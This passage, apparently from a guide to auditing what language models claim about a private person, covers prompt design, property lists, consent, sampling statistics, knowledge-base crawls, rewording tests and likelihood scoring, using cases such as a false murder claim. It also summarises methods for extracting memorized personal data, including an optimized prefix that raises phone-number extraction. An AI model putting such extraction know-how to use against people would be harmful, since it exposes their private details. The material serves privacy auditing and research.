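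| System prompt | Not possible in most chat products; in the API, leave it empty or write a neutral one | The auditor's own prompt in full, or the product, plan and country |
| Model updates | Choose a dated version in the API; not possible in most chat products | The exact model identifier, the provider, and the date and time of each answer |

Wang and Song provide a good example of the last row. They record identifiers such as "gpt-5.6-luna-medium", their two test dates and the cloud service they used, and state that they sent every prompt in a separate session.

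For most audits, the best plan is to put the full list of questions to the API, then repeat any question that produced a serious claim in the chat product, where other people are more likely to see the claim. A data protection lawyer whom Staufer and Morehouse consulted similarly wanted their tool to show the model version, the time and the exact prompts, and to encourage people to try those prompts in the ordinary chatbot and keep a link to the result. If the answer is defamatory, a screen recording or a downloaded copy is safer than a link, since anyone who has the link may be able to open it.

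### From 5,824 properties to 50

An auditor needs a list of questions to go beyond a few obvious ones. Staufer started with Wikidata, whose editors have used 5,824 different properties to describe people. He kept the properties whose values, such as names, dates and quantities, could go into a sentence, and removed any that appeared for fewer than 100 people. This left 243 properties. Counting how often each one appeared took about 130 hours of computing.

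Staufer and Morehouse reduced these to 50 for their tool. They removed 73 profession-specific properties, such as bowling style, chess rating and time spent in space. They also dropped properties that concern the dead, such as burial date, and those that help editors organise Wikidata. They removed others because they overlapped or would not fit into the one to three words that the tool's display required. The remaining 50 cover demographics, names, origins, physical features, work, family, interests and a "high sensitivity" group made up of blood type, medical condition, phone number, convictions, place of detention and number of people killed.

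The list would have caught the main claim about Holmen, since it includes convictions and the number of people killed. It would probably have missed the false embezzlement claim about Mark Walters, because that was only an accusation, and the list has no property for accusations, investigations, lawsuits or dismissals. These can hurt a person as much as a conviction, and a model could produce them for someone with a clean record.

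The list covers some relationships, including parents, children, spouses and even godparents, but not friends, former partners, business associates or enemies. It also omits email addresses. For opinions, it includes religion, political ideology and party membership, so an audit based on it would not reveal that a model attributes a racist remark or opposition to vaccination to someone.

Staufer and colleagues' list of properties leaves out reputation. They acknowledge that it consists mostly of facts that someone can check, while personal data can also include judgments about people. Their example, "Anna's father was a good cook", combines a family relationship with an opinion. An auditor can check who Anna's father is but not whether he cooked well. Such judgments can still affect how a system treats someone. In Wang and Song's test, giving an applicant a celebrity's name raised Gemini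 3.8 Flash's rating of their leadership by 0.28 points when the note listed only hobbies. The same model never filled in a celebrity's occupation, so an audit confined to factual properties would have missed this effect.

The list has these gaps because it came from Wikidata, which mostly describes people with some public profile and whose editors record facts that have a source. The 50 properties are a sensible core, but an auditor should add questions about accusations, disputes, attributed statements and reputation, and some that are specific to the person. A teacher might ask about complaints from parents, and a landlord might ask about evictions. The auditor should also ask each added question about the invented name, because a question about evictions might produce an eviction story for any landlord.

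### Properties with several true values

The auditor also needs to write down the correct answers before seeing the model's, which is hard because people can have several languages, employers and former homes. The 100 famous people in Staufer and Morehouse's tests had an average of 1.82 true values per property. Staufer accepted any recorded value as correct without checking whether it was still true, so a job someone left twenty years ago counted the same as their present one. That is reasonable for measuring what a model has learned, but it is not enough for Jane Doe if the model keeps naming an employer that dismissed her.

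Suppose she lived in Berlin until 2021 and has lived in Stuttgart since, and that she worked for a bank before joining a hospital. The auditor's answer sheet should list all four values with their dates. "Berlin" is then an outdated answer, which differs from a false one such as "Munich" and may need a different correction. Asking where she lives now, where she has lived and where she lived in 2019 can show whether the model separates past from present. Staufer and colleagues say it is largely unclear how models tell recent facts from old ones, so the auditor shouldn't assume that the most frequent answer is the current one.

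The answer sheet should also specify how precise an answer has to be. Staufer and Morehouse's scoring marked GPT-5 wrong for saying that the artist Hokusai lived in Japan, because Wikidata listed Uraga, a district of a Japanese city. It marked Grok-3 wrong for saying that the German president worked at Schloss Bellevue, his official residence in Berlin, because the recorded answer was Berlin. An auditor can avoid this by deciding in advance which broader and narrower answers to accept. For a private person, a narrower answer may be more worrying. A model that gives Jane Doe's street reveals much more than one that gives her city, although both are correct.

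For many properties, the true value is "none". Most people have no convictions and no pseudonym, and the answer sheet should record this. Otherwise an auditor may think there is nothing to check and leave out the questions that would reveal an invented crime.

### Consent and the privacy cost of asking

A stalker or an employer could investigate Jane Doe with the same questions she uses to check her own profile. Staufer and Morehouse had users agree not to use their tool to find out about other people, but that promise is easy to break. Someone who audits on another person's behalf should get written permission that names the systems, the questions and how long the auditor will keep the answers. Under the GDPR, a consultant or researcher who collects answers about Jane Doe will usually become a controller too, and will need a legal basis. The audit may also turn up claims about her namesakes,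 who have not agreed to it. The auditor needs to keep enough of those answers to show the mix-up, and can delete the rest.

Every question also reveals something about the person to the company that runs the model. With the tool's method, testing a single medical condition sends Jane Doe's name to the provider 105 times, five of them with the first two letters of her real diagnosis. Staufer and colleagues explain that the diagnosis is shortened only to make the method work with chat APIs, though some readers took it for a privacy measure. The tool doesn't keep the values that users enter, but it can't control what the provider keeps. Adding identifiers to separate her from her namesakes gives the provider more information about her.

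An auditor can limit this by checking how long the provider stores API requests and whether it trains on them, and by asking open questions that do not contain the true answer. If the model's weights are public, the auditor can run it on their own computer and send nothing to anyone. ChatGPT cannot be run this way, so Holmen would have to decide whether learning what it believes about him is worth telling OpenAI more about himself.

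People seem to feel this tension. Staufer and Morehouse asked 155 EU residents to rate, from 1 to 4, how concerned they would be if a model knew or made up various facts about them. They were most concerned about their phone number (3.62 on average), residence (3.52) and medical condition (3.40). A separate group of 303 people then used the tool, and each could choose three properties to test. Only four chose their phone number and nine their medical condition, while 105 chose sex or gender. GPT-4o got none of the phone numbers or medical conditions right, but so few tests are very little evidence that it would also fail for other people.

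The survey respondents and the tool's users were different people, so the results cannot show that the same individuals feared one thing and tested another. Staufer and colleagues suggest that users avoided sensitive items when the screen also offered harmless ones. Users may also have disliked typing a diagnosis into a website to find out whether a chatbot knew it. Either way, an audit that lets people pick their questions as they go will tend to miss what worries them most. It is better to list the sensitive properties from the start, explain what each question sends to the provider, and let the person remove any they do not want asked. The auditor should record those as untested, so that nobody later assumes the model was asked and gave no answer.

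## Open questions and how many answers to collect

A list of properties can only reveal claims that somebody thought to ask about. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen et al., 2024) calls this "availability bias", a term from psychology for judging by whatever comes to mind most easily. Even a list that includes convictions would not include a question about a pond in Trondheim. To find unexpected claims, an auditor has to ask open questions, and ask each one many times because the answers vary. The auditor then has to work out how many answers are enough and roughly how much the audit has missed.

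### Prompts that leave the subject open

VISCHER has two standard prompts. "What do you know about [name]?" allows a short answer or an admission of ignorance, while "500 Words about [name]" sets a length, so a model that has learned two facts about Jane Doe has to fill most of the 500 words with something else. The second prompt is therefore useful for finding invented claims, but it exaggerates how often an ordinary user would come across them.

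Even a hint about length has a large effect. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, list facts about millions of people, places and things, and their prompt suggested how many facts to give based on the subject's popularity. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) reused the prompt with small changes, and its version suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. In Hu and colleagues' results, about 860,000 subjects had 10 facts and 66,000 had 50, and most of the others were close to one of these numbers. These counts probably reflect the prompt more than what the model had learned, since it is very unlikely to have learned exactly ten things about so many subjects.

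Giordano and Razniewski's version also tells the model to return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject. An auditor should include at least one prompt with a way out like this. A reasonable set for Jane Doe would be:

- "Who is Jane Doe?"
- "What do you know about Jane Doe?"
- "Write 500 words about Jane Doe."
- "Give a timeline of Jane Doe's life."
- "List every fact you know about Jane Doe. If you don't know of her, return an empty list."

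The auditor should run each prompt as many times with the control name as with Jane Doe's. If the model also writes 500 confident words about an invented person, the auditor will know how much of Jane Doe's biography could be filler.

The auditor should send each prompt to the model many times, each time in a new session and at a temperature above 0. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, repeatedly asked models to name mathematical theorems. They got the largest number of distinct theorems at a temperature of 1, with no cut-off for unlikely tokens. In a chat product, the auditor usually has to accept the company's settings, but other users get their answers under the same settings.

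### Turning answers into a list of claims

The auditor next splits each answer into single claims. "Jane Doe, a nurse from Stuttgart, won a regional award in 2019" contains an occupation, a home town, an award and a date, and the model may repeat only some of these in other answers. Each claim should keep its qualifiers, because "some reports suggest she was dismissed" is weaker than "she was dismissed". A program that reduces claims to triples may record the two identically.

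Answers can also repeat the same item in different words. In an example from Giordano and Razniewski, one answer might mention the "Marduk Temple" and another the "Temple of Marduk". Software usually matches such duplicates using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Giordano and Razniewski had GPT-4.1-mini list facts about ancient Babylon in ten runs. The names in any two runs overlapped by only about a third when they had to match exactly, and by 58% when near-identical meanings counted as matches.

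Automatic merging also makes mistakes that matter in an audit. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, found that one system had merged the relations "founder" and "founder of", which point in opposite directions. The same mistake could record that an employer sued a woman when in fact she sued the employer. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB Studio*, checked 61 cases in which their software had merged a new mention into an existing entry, and estimated that 78% of such merges were correct. A more cautious setting raised the precision of merges from 73% to 87%, but left 1,104 entries about Babylon instead of 662.

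The cautious setting is the better choice for an audit. A duplicate wastes a little of the auditor's time, but a bad merge could count "accused of fraud" as "convicted of fraud". Someone should check by hand every merge that involves a serious claim.

### Following up each new name

The answer to an open question about Jane Doe will usually mention other people, places and organisations, and the auditor should ask about each of them. If an answer names a hospital as her employer, the auditor can ask what the model associates with the hospital and who has worked there. The auditor should ask each question in a new session, worded so that it doesn't assume the earlier claim is true. If asked "Why did the hospital dismiss Jane Doe?", the model will probably give a reason even if the hospital never dismissed her.

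Computer scientists have automated this procedure and call it crawling, after the programs that explore the web by following links. Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) published an early version in *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*. As Ghosh and colleagues describe it, the program took a starting name, generated other forms of it, asked the model which relations applied, then asked for the value of each. It collected about 70 triples per starting name within two steps.

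Hu and colleagues made the method fast enough for a very large crawl, which they named GPTKB. They began with Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who imagined linked documents in 1945, and prompted GPT-4o-mini for facts about him as triples. They then used the model to pick out the names in its answers and queried it about each one in turn. The crawl reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. They stopped it at the tenth level.

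Two more crawls followed. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 in *GPTKB v1.5*, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* describes GPTKB 2.0, which used GPT-5.1 and took 70 days and 47.7 million requests. The newest version writes a short description of each thing it finds and includes it in the next question, so that facts about the film *Munich* do not end up under the city. This automates what adding "from Stuttgart" to Jane Doe's name does by hand.

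| Crawl | Model | Claims collected | Subjects | Cost | Accuracy in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 | 31% true, 61% plausible, 7% false |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,000 | 75% true |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 | 94.5% true, 2% false |

The accuracy figures are not fully comparable. For the first two crawls, another AI model read five web search results per claim and judged whether they supported it. For the third, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that people checked 200 claims and an AI system judged 1,000. The AI system rated 92.8% of its claims true when it saw the description of the subject, but only 80% without it. A person or program checking claims about Jane Doe therefore needs to know which Jane Doe they concern.

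GPTKB v1.5 contains about 1.2 million people. Ghosh and colleagues rated 74.2% of the claims in its "persons" category true and 19.3% false. They also collected 50 claims that they could not verify as correct. In 32 of these, the subject was real but the value was wrong, though usually close to the right answer. For example, the crawl listed William McKinley as representing Ohio's 7th congressional district, but he had represented a different one. An auditor should expect similar near misses, such as the wrong hospital in the right city, which are easy to overlook.

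Follow-up questions matter partly because models often make a link in only one direction. In GPTKB v1.5, 16% of marriages appeared under both spouses. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing links, it gave the right name 9 times, no answer 13 times and a wrong answer 78 times. A model might therefore name Jane Doe when asked about her husband but not mention him when asked about her.

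The crawl found phone numbers for only two people and an email address for one, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1's knowledge contains almost nothing sensitive. This is weak evidence about private individuals, because the prompts asked for facts in general and never for a phone number, and the crawl found people only when an answer about something else mentioned them.

Anyone can now run a crawl with GPTKB Studio, which lets a user choose the model, topic and starting name, and set limits on time and cost. Giordano and colleagues tried it on Radebeul, a small town near Dresden, and got 41 claims in two minutes. A crawl about a private person may produce similarly few claims.

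If it produces far more, the model is probably inventing claims. Three of the five models that Giordano and Razniewski ran on their own hardware never finished the Babylon crawl. One, Llama 4 Scout, had produced 2.5 million claims, most of them invented, when the researchers stopped it after four days, whereas GPT-4.1-mini finished with about 12,000. Another got stuck adding syllables to a king's name ("Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu"). For one person, two steps from the name should normally be enough, and going further would mostly collect information about people unrelated to the audit.

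One crawl is not enough either. GPT-4.1-mini produced 14 claims about the Babylonian king Hammurabi in one run and 40 in another. It produced the same seven claims about the Celestial Bull in two of ten runs and none in the other eight. Runs agreed less on subjects that appear less in Wikidata, so results for someone like Jane Doe will probably vary a lot.

Giordano and Razniewski keep only claims that appear in at least three of ten runs. This rule works well for finding associations a model makes consistently, but it would discard the murder story about Holmen if that story appeared only once. An auditor should list the rare claims separately, with the number of times each appeared.

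### How many answers are enough

Suppose a claim appears in a share p of all answers to a prompt. The chance that a single answer lacks it is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent answers all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a chance c of seeing the claim at least once, the auditor needs

n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

| How often the claim appears | Answers for a 50% chance of seeing it | For 95% | For 99% |
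|---|---|---|---|
| 1 answer in 10 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 20 | 14 | 59 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Someone who asks a chatbot about themselves ten times has a 60% chance of missing a claim that appears in 5% of answers. Rare claims still matter because other people ask too. If the murder story appeared in 1% of answers about Holmen, and 100 strangers each asked once, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them read it.

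The formula also applies when a claim never appears. If a claim appears in none of 300 answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 1%. For n answers, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This limit never reaches zero, so the auditor can report that a claim is rare under these conditions, but not that the model will never make it.

For most audits, 300 answers per system is a sensible target. Detecting claims that appear in one in 1,000 answers, rather than one in 100, takes ten times as many answers, and someone has to split each answer into claims.

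### Calculating the chance instead of sampling

An auditor with the right access can sometimes calculate p directly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) does this for passages from a model's training text. In the usual test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and check whether it continues with the next 50 word for word. They normally run the test once, at temperature 0, so the result is either yes or no.

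Hayes and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. The model matched the first 36 tokens of the continuation but ranked the correct next token second. The standard test took the top-ranked token instead, so the text diverged and the result was "no". With ordinary random sampling, the model would reproduce the whole continuation 16.2% of the time. By the formula above, 17 attempts would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

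Multiplying the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens gives p in a single pass through the model, without generating those attempts. The formula then gives the number of attempts needed for any chosen chance of success. The researchers checked this against real samples of 1,000 answers, and the two agreed.

They then tested 10,000 emails from the US energy company Enron, which were in the training text of Pythia, a family of small open models. For the version with 2.8 billion weights, the standard test extracted 1.3% of the emails, while repeated sampling could extract at most 9.04%. For the version with 12 billion, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. An auditor who asks only at a temperature of 0 could miss most of what a model can reproduce.

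With enough attempts, a model might also produce a passage by luck. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails from another collection that the model had not seen. These emails served the same purpose as a control name. They counted an email as extractable if the chance of producing it at least once was 90% or more. Even with 500,000 attempts, only 0.3% of the unseen emails qualified, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

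*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applies the method to books. The method has three drawbacks for auditing a person. It needs the model's probabilities for a text the auditor chooses, which the interfaces to commercial chat models rarely provide. The auditor also has to know the text already, so the method can measure only claims the auditor suspects (the next section describes other ways to do this). Finally, it measures one exact wording, although a model could describe the same crime in thousands of ways.

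### Estimating what is still missing

How often each claim appears in the sample gives some indication of how many have not appeared yet. If nearly every claim has appeared many times, there are probably few left to find, but if many have appeared only once, the sample has probably missed others.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next claim mentioned will be new. If the auditor has counted N mentions in total, and f₁ claims appeared exactly once, that chance is about f₁/N. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park (*Besting Good–Turing*, 2025).

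A second estimate, Chao1, which the statistician Anne Chao developed for counting species, gives a minimum for the number of distinct claims. With S distinct claims so far, of which f₂ appeared exactly twice, the total is at least about

S + f₁² / (2f₂)

The formula follows from assuming that each claim has its own average number of appearances, λ, in a sample of this size, and that the counts follow the Poisson distribution, the usual one for independent rare events. The expected number of claims that never appear, f₀, is then the sum of e^−λ over all claims. The expected number that appear once, f₁, is the sum of λe^−λ, and the expected number that appear twice, f₂, is the sum of λ²e^−λ/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂, so f₀ ≥ f₁²/(2f₂). The two sides are equal only if all claims are equally common, and claims about a person never are, so the true total is usually higher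 than the formula's estimate.

Suppose an auditor collects 40 answers about Jane Doe with ten claims in each, for a total of 400 mentions. After merging, there are 60 distinct claims, of which 20 appeared once and 8 appeared twice. Good–Turing gives 20/400, so about 5% of further mentions would be new, or one new claim every two answers. Chao1 gives 60 + 400/16 = 85, so at least 25 claims have not appeared yet. Those 25 claims together make up about 5% of mentions, so each is rare.

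These numbers depend heavily on how the auditor merges reworded claims. If five of the 20 claims that appeared once are rewordings of common ones, there are 55 distinct claims, 15 of which appeared once, and the Chao1 estimate falls from 85 to 69. An auditor should therefore recheck the claims that appeared once or twice before calculating the estimate. If no claim appeared exactly twice, the formula would divide by zero, so statisticians replace the second term with f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)).

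Both estimates also assume that mentions are independent, but claims within one answer are not. The reply to Holmen included claims about two dead boys, a pond, a date, a conviction, an attempted murder and a 21-year sentence. If it had been one of 40 answers, it would have added half a dozen single claims, all from one invention. The auditor should check how many answers the single claims come from, and count a claim only once per answer.

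Invention is a deeper problem, because a model has learned a limited number of things about Jane Doe but can make up any number more. If 100 answers name 90 different employers, Chao1 will give an enormous total that means very little. The high share of claims that appear only once is still informative, because it shows that the model has no settled answer.

Li and colleagues built a more elaborate version, called KnowSum, to estimate how much models know but have not yet shown. They asked nine models for 20 theorems at a time, repeating the request 30,000 times for most models. They discarded any theorem they couldn't find in reference sources, merged different names for the same one, and counted how often each appeared. They then used a smoothed form of Good–Turing to predict how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers. ChatGPT-4o had named 702 theorems, and the estimated total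 was 1,189. Across their experiments, which also covered diseases, medical search and open-ended ideas, they report that models typically showed 20% to 50% of the estimated total.

As a check, Li and colleagues hid part of the answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times the size of the visible part, whereas the estimated totals rely on a hundredfold extrapolation. Some of those totals are impossible. For the model Mistral-7B, the method estimated 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 human diseases of all kinds, which include the first group. It produced similar contradictions for two other models' theorems.

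An auditor can trust such estimates up to perhaps two or three times the number of answers collected. KnowSum also discards every false item, but an audit has to keep them because the false claims may matter most.

### Why the numbers hold only for the prompts used

These calculations apply only to the prompts used, because the rate p depends on both the claim and the prompt. A dismissal might appear in one in 10,000 answers to "Who is Jane Doe?" and in half of the answers to "Has Jane Doe ever had trouble at work?" Even a very large number of answers to the first question would reveal little about the answers to the second. When Li and colleagues gave the same model clearer instructions and asked for more theorems at a time, both the number of theorems they saw and the estimated totals rose.

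Answers to a single prompt also tend to repeat each other. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about Vannevar Bush 100 times. It gave about 21 facts in each of 52 runs and about 38 in each of another 32. The 52 shorter answers contained 1,116 facts but only 79 different ones, so each fact appeared about 14 times on average. An auditor who had seen only those answers would have concluded that little was left to find, even though other answers to the same prompt gave nearly twice as many facts.

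Spreading the 300 answers over several prompts is better than using only one. With five prompts and 60 answers each, a claim that never appears has an average rate below about 1% across the five, but for any one prompt, 60 answers only show that the rate is below about 5%. The auditor should estimate rates for each prompt and for all of them together, and note which claims appeared under only one. If the fifth prompt still produces many claims that the first four did not, the auditor should add prompts before collecting more answers to the existing ones.

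### Public self-check sites

Some websites offer a quick version of this work. The best known is In the Weights, which Joey Flynn and Thomas Dimson built, according to The Decoder's *Website "In the Weights" shows whether AI models know who you are*. A visitor types a name, and the site reports how strongly a range of models recognise it. The site queries many models in parallel and clusters the responses, according to the maker's description, reproduced in FeedBagel's *Are You in the Weights?*. beSpacific's *Are You In the Weights* lists 13 of the models, from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 down to Llama 3.2 1B, which is small enough to run on a phone.

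The site combines the results into a strength score. The Decoder reports a maximum of 996, for names such as Mozart and Taylor Swift, and scores of 175 and 262 for two of its own writers. Digital Today reports that the site also marks possible hallucinations and lists low-confidence answers separately.

A model recognises a name mainly because the name appeared often enough in its training text. Nobody judged the person to be important, although the site, as quoted by beSpacific, tells people with a high score that their "existence was deemed important" in the making of AI.

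The score also depends heavily on which models the site includes. *Who's in the weights?*, an outside experiment, ran 291 people through the site. One model's average confidence was about 90 out of 100 and another's was about 18, and the 13 answers for the same person could fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The models' rankings of who was better known matched moderately well, with a typical correlation of 0.65, except for the smallest model's, which barely matched the others. These confidence figures are somewhat suspect, given how often Wang and Song's models claimed to know people with invented names.

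The main limitation for an audit is that the site measures recognition, while harm usually comes from particular claims. A chatbot may still make detailed claims about someone with a low score. Holmen was unknown to the public, yet ChatGPT produced a detailed biography that falsely described him as a murderer. Staufer and Morehouse's tool tests claims, but only those on its list. In the Weights is a reasonable first step for finding which models respond to a name at all, and its list of wrong candidates can reveal namesakes the auditor didn't know about.

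## Testing one claim in many wordings

Open questions give the auditor a list of claims, some of which may have come up only once. For each serious claim, the auditor then has to find out whether the model makes it however people ask, or only in reply to one particular question. Suppose several answers say that Jane Doe lives in Stuttgart. Repeating "Where does Jane Doe live?" only tests how much the answer varies by chance. The model may answer differently when somebody asks where she is based or which city she calls home.

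### How much the wording matters

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four public tests and put every version to 13 models. They always used the most likely token, so that any differences would come from the wording and not from random sampling. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the original questions correctly and averaged 37.4% across all the wordings. But for 29.7% of the questions, its grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) depended on the wording. The average barely changed because the model gained almost as many correct answers as it lost.

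That is reassuring for someone comparing models by their average scores, but not for Jane Doe, who cares about particular claims. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that the same model gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of multiple-choice questions when the wording changed. The newest models probably vary less. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, larger models in the same family were steadier, as were models that reasoned before answering, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated the variation.

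In 2021, before chatbots became popular, Elazar and colleagues published ParaRel, a collection of factual statements with a blank to fill in, each in several wordings. The language models of the time often filled the blank differently when the wording changed.

If a model gets a fact right in one wording and wrong in another, it may have learned the fact but failed to retrieve it. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) takes this view and treats such inconsistency as a practical sign of unstable knowledge, since nobody can directly establish whether a model "knows" something. But the correct answer may also have been a lucky guess. A single answer, right or wrong, is therefore weak evidence of whether the model has learned the fact.

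### Writing the wordings

The wordings have to mean the same thing, or the auditor will mistake a change in the question for a change in the model's answer. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write their rewordings and discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. The same model and a separate program then checked that each rewording asked for exactly the same information. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed that the meaning was the same in 92% to 98% of them.

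In Staufer and Morehouse's 50-property tool, the sentences for a property do not always test the same claim. For "number of people killed", the tool uses sentences in which the person has killed, murdered or executed a number of people. A driver in a fatal accident may have killed someone without murdering anyone, so a model can answer these differently without being inconsistent. One sentence for sexual orientation reads "[name] identifies as", which a model could reasonably complete with a gender or a nationality.

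The auditor should write the rewordings beforehand and send each one in a new session, rather than have the chatbot reword the question and then answer it in the same conversation. Faghih and colleagues tested the single-conversation method as a way to improve answers, and the share of correct answers rose for six of seven models. For GPT-3.5, it rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but the share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because the model declined to answer much less often. In an audit, this method would add false claims that an ordinary question might not have produced.

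About ten wordings are enough for most claims. If the model makes a claim in all of five wordings, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it would do so in more than about 55% of similar wordings. With 11 out of 11, the figure is about 76%. When the model makes the claim in all n wordings, the figure is 0.05 to the power 1/n. This assumes that the wordings are a random sample of the ways people ask, which is never quite true. In a chat product, the auditor also has to repeat each wording several times and keep a separate count for each.

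### ProPILE, an early self-test

*ProPILE* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) gave people an early tool for testing a model with their own details. Someone enters, say, their name, email address and phone number. The tool puts all but one of these into several differently worded sentences and checks whether the model supplies the missing one. For Jane Doe, a sentence might give her name and email address and end with "and her phone number is".

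The researchers tried this on OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion weights. Much of its training text was public, so they could collect the phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses of 10,000 people who appeared in it. On average, the model gave a person's real details a higher probability than details taken at random from someone else. The more wordings they used, the more often the model reproduced a detail exactly.

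Adding a phone number to the name made exact matches for the email address about five times as common, but Staufer found that adding facts lowered his scores. The kind of fact may explain the difference. Email addresses and phone numbers often appear side by side on web pages, but knowing someone's occupation doesn't help much in predicting how many children they have.

Kim and colleagues also showed that a few wordings can miss information a model is able to produce. With five handwritten wordings, the model produced the right phone number 0.0047% of the time. They then used the model's weights and the details of 128 other people to compute an artificial prefix that made phone numbers as likely as possible, and the rate rose to 1.3%. No ordinary user could type that prefix, because it consists of numbers rather than words. Still, an auditor who fails to get a claim with five wordings can't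 conclude that the model is unable to produce it.

### Scoring a claim against false alternatives

ProPILE covers only five kinds of information. Staufer's WikiMem method covers all 243 of his properties and does more to separate what a model associates with one person from what it would generate about anyone. It requires the model's probabilities for sentences the auditor chooses, so it works best on models with public weights.

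The test starts with 11 wordings for each property: a plain sentence, such as "Jane Doe's residence is Stuttgart", and ten rewordings. One language model wrote 50 candidates for each property, and another ranked them by how well they kept the meaning and how much they differed from each other. Staufer then took 100 false alternatives from other people's Wikidata entries, so that Stuttgart is compared with other places rather than random words. He calculated the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of each wording with the claimed value and with each alternative, which makes 11 × 101 = 1,111 sentences for one claim about one name.

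Comparing these NLLs directly would favour a big city such as Berlin for almost anyone, so the score corrects for what the model would say about other people:

s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α × average of [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h̃, v)]

Here h is the person's name, v is the value, h₀ is the generic subject "This person", and h̃ is a garbled version of the name, such as "Enaj Doe". The first bracket measures how much more likely the value becomes when the sentence names Jane Doe instead of "this person". The rest of the formula averages the same measure over the garbled names and subtracts the result, to remove the effect of how the name looks or sounds. The weight of this correction is α, which Staufer set to 1.

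The following example uses invented NLLs for one wording and only three false alternatives.

| Value | NLL with "This person" | NLL with "Jane Doe" | Average NLL with garbled names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart (true) | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Berlin | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Munich | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.2 | −0.2 |
| Vienna | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.0 | −0.1 |

Berlin has the lowest NLL with Jane Doe's name, so a direct comparison would favor it, but it is almost as likely when "this person" replaces her name. Stuttgart's score is (7.0 − 5.0) − (7.0 − 6.8) = 1.8, the highest of the four, so it ranks first and this wording counts as a success. If Jane Doe had several true values, the wording would count as a success if any of them ranked first. Staufer also treats near-identical answers, such as "English" and "British English", as the same.

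With α set to 1, the generic person has no effect on the score. Stuttgart's 7.0 is added once and subtracted once, which leaves 6.8 for the garbled names minus 5.0 for the real name, or 1.8. If the garbled names are too close to the real one, the model may still connect them with the person, and the correction will remove a real association. Had they given Stuttgart an NLL of 5.1, its score would have been 0.1, level with Berlin. An auditor should therefore also calculate the score with α at 0. If a claim ranks first at 0 but not at 1, the model may be inferring it from the name, or it may be recognizing the person despite the misspelling.

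### The lead margin and the z-score

The lead margin measures how narrowly or easily a value takes first place. It is the winner's score minus the best score among the false alternatives, which in the example is 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7. Staufer converts margins to z-scores to make them comparable between claims. He gives every value a margin, calculated as its score minus the best score among all the others, so the margin is normally negative for every value except the winner. In the example the margins are 1.7, −1.7, −1.9 and −2.0, with a mean of about −0.98 and a standard deviation of about 1.55. The winner's z-score is therefore (1.7 + 0.98) / 1.55, or about 1.73.

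With n values, the z-score can never exceed the square root of n − 1, which is 1.73 for four values and 10 for 101. Z-scores from tests with different numbers of alternatives are therefore not comparable. Even if all 101 scores were random draws from a normal distribution, the highest would typically have a z-score of about 2.8. Staufer reports an average of 2.73 for the smallest model he tested and 3.77 for the largest LLaMA model, so the lower figure is no higher than chance would produce. A z-score is informative only when compared with the z-scores of control names on the same test.

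The rank test can also mislead when the claim is an accusation, because every alternative in "Arve Hjalmar Holmen is convicted of" is a crime and one must rank first, even if the model would never bring up a conviction unprompted. If murder ranked first, that would show the model gives it the highest probability of the crimes tested, but not that the model would otherwise describe him as a criminal. An auditor testing an accusation should include "no crime" among the alternatives, run the same test with several control names, and check the model's output for prompts about the person that don't mention crime.

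### Results for 200 people

Staufer tested 15 open models, ranging from 410 million to 70 billion parameters, on 200 people from Wikidata. He chose 100 people with a strong web presence and 100 with a weak one, based on the length, page views and number of language versions of their Wikipedia articles. He tested the models on each person's occupation, languages, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. For Meta's LLaMA 3.1-8B, the average success rate was 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the lesser-known ones. Even the lesser-known people were in Wikidata, so these figures are weak evidence about people with no public profile.

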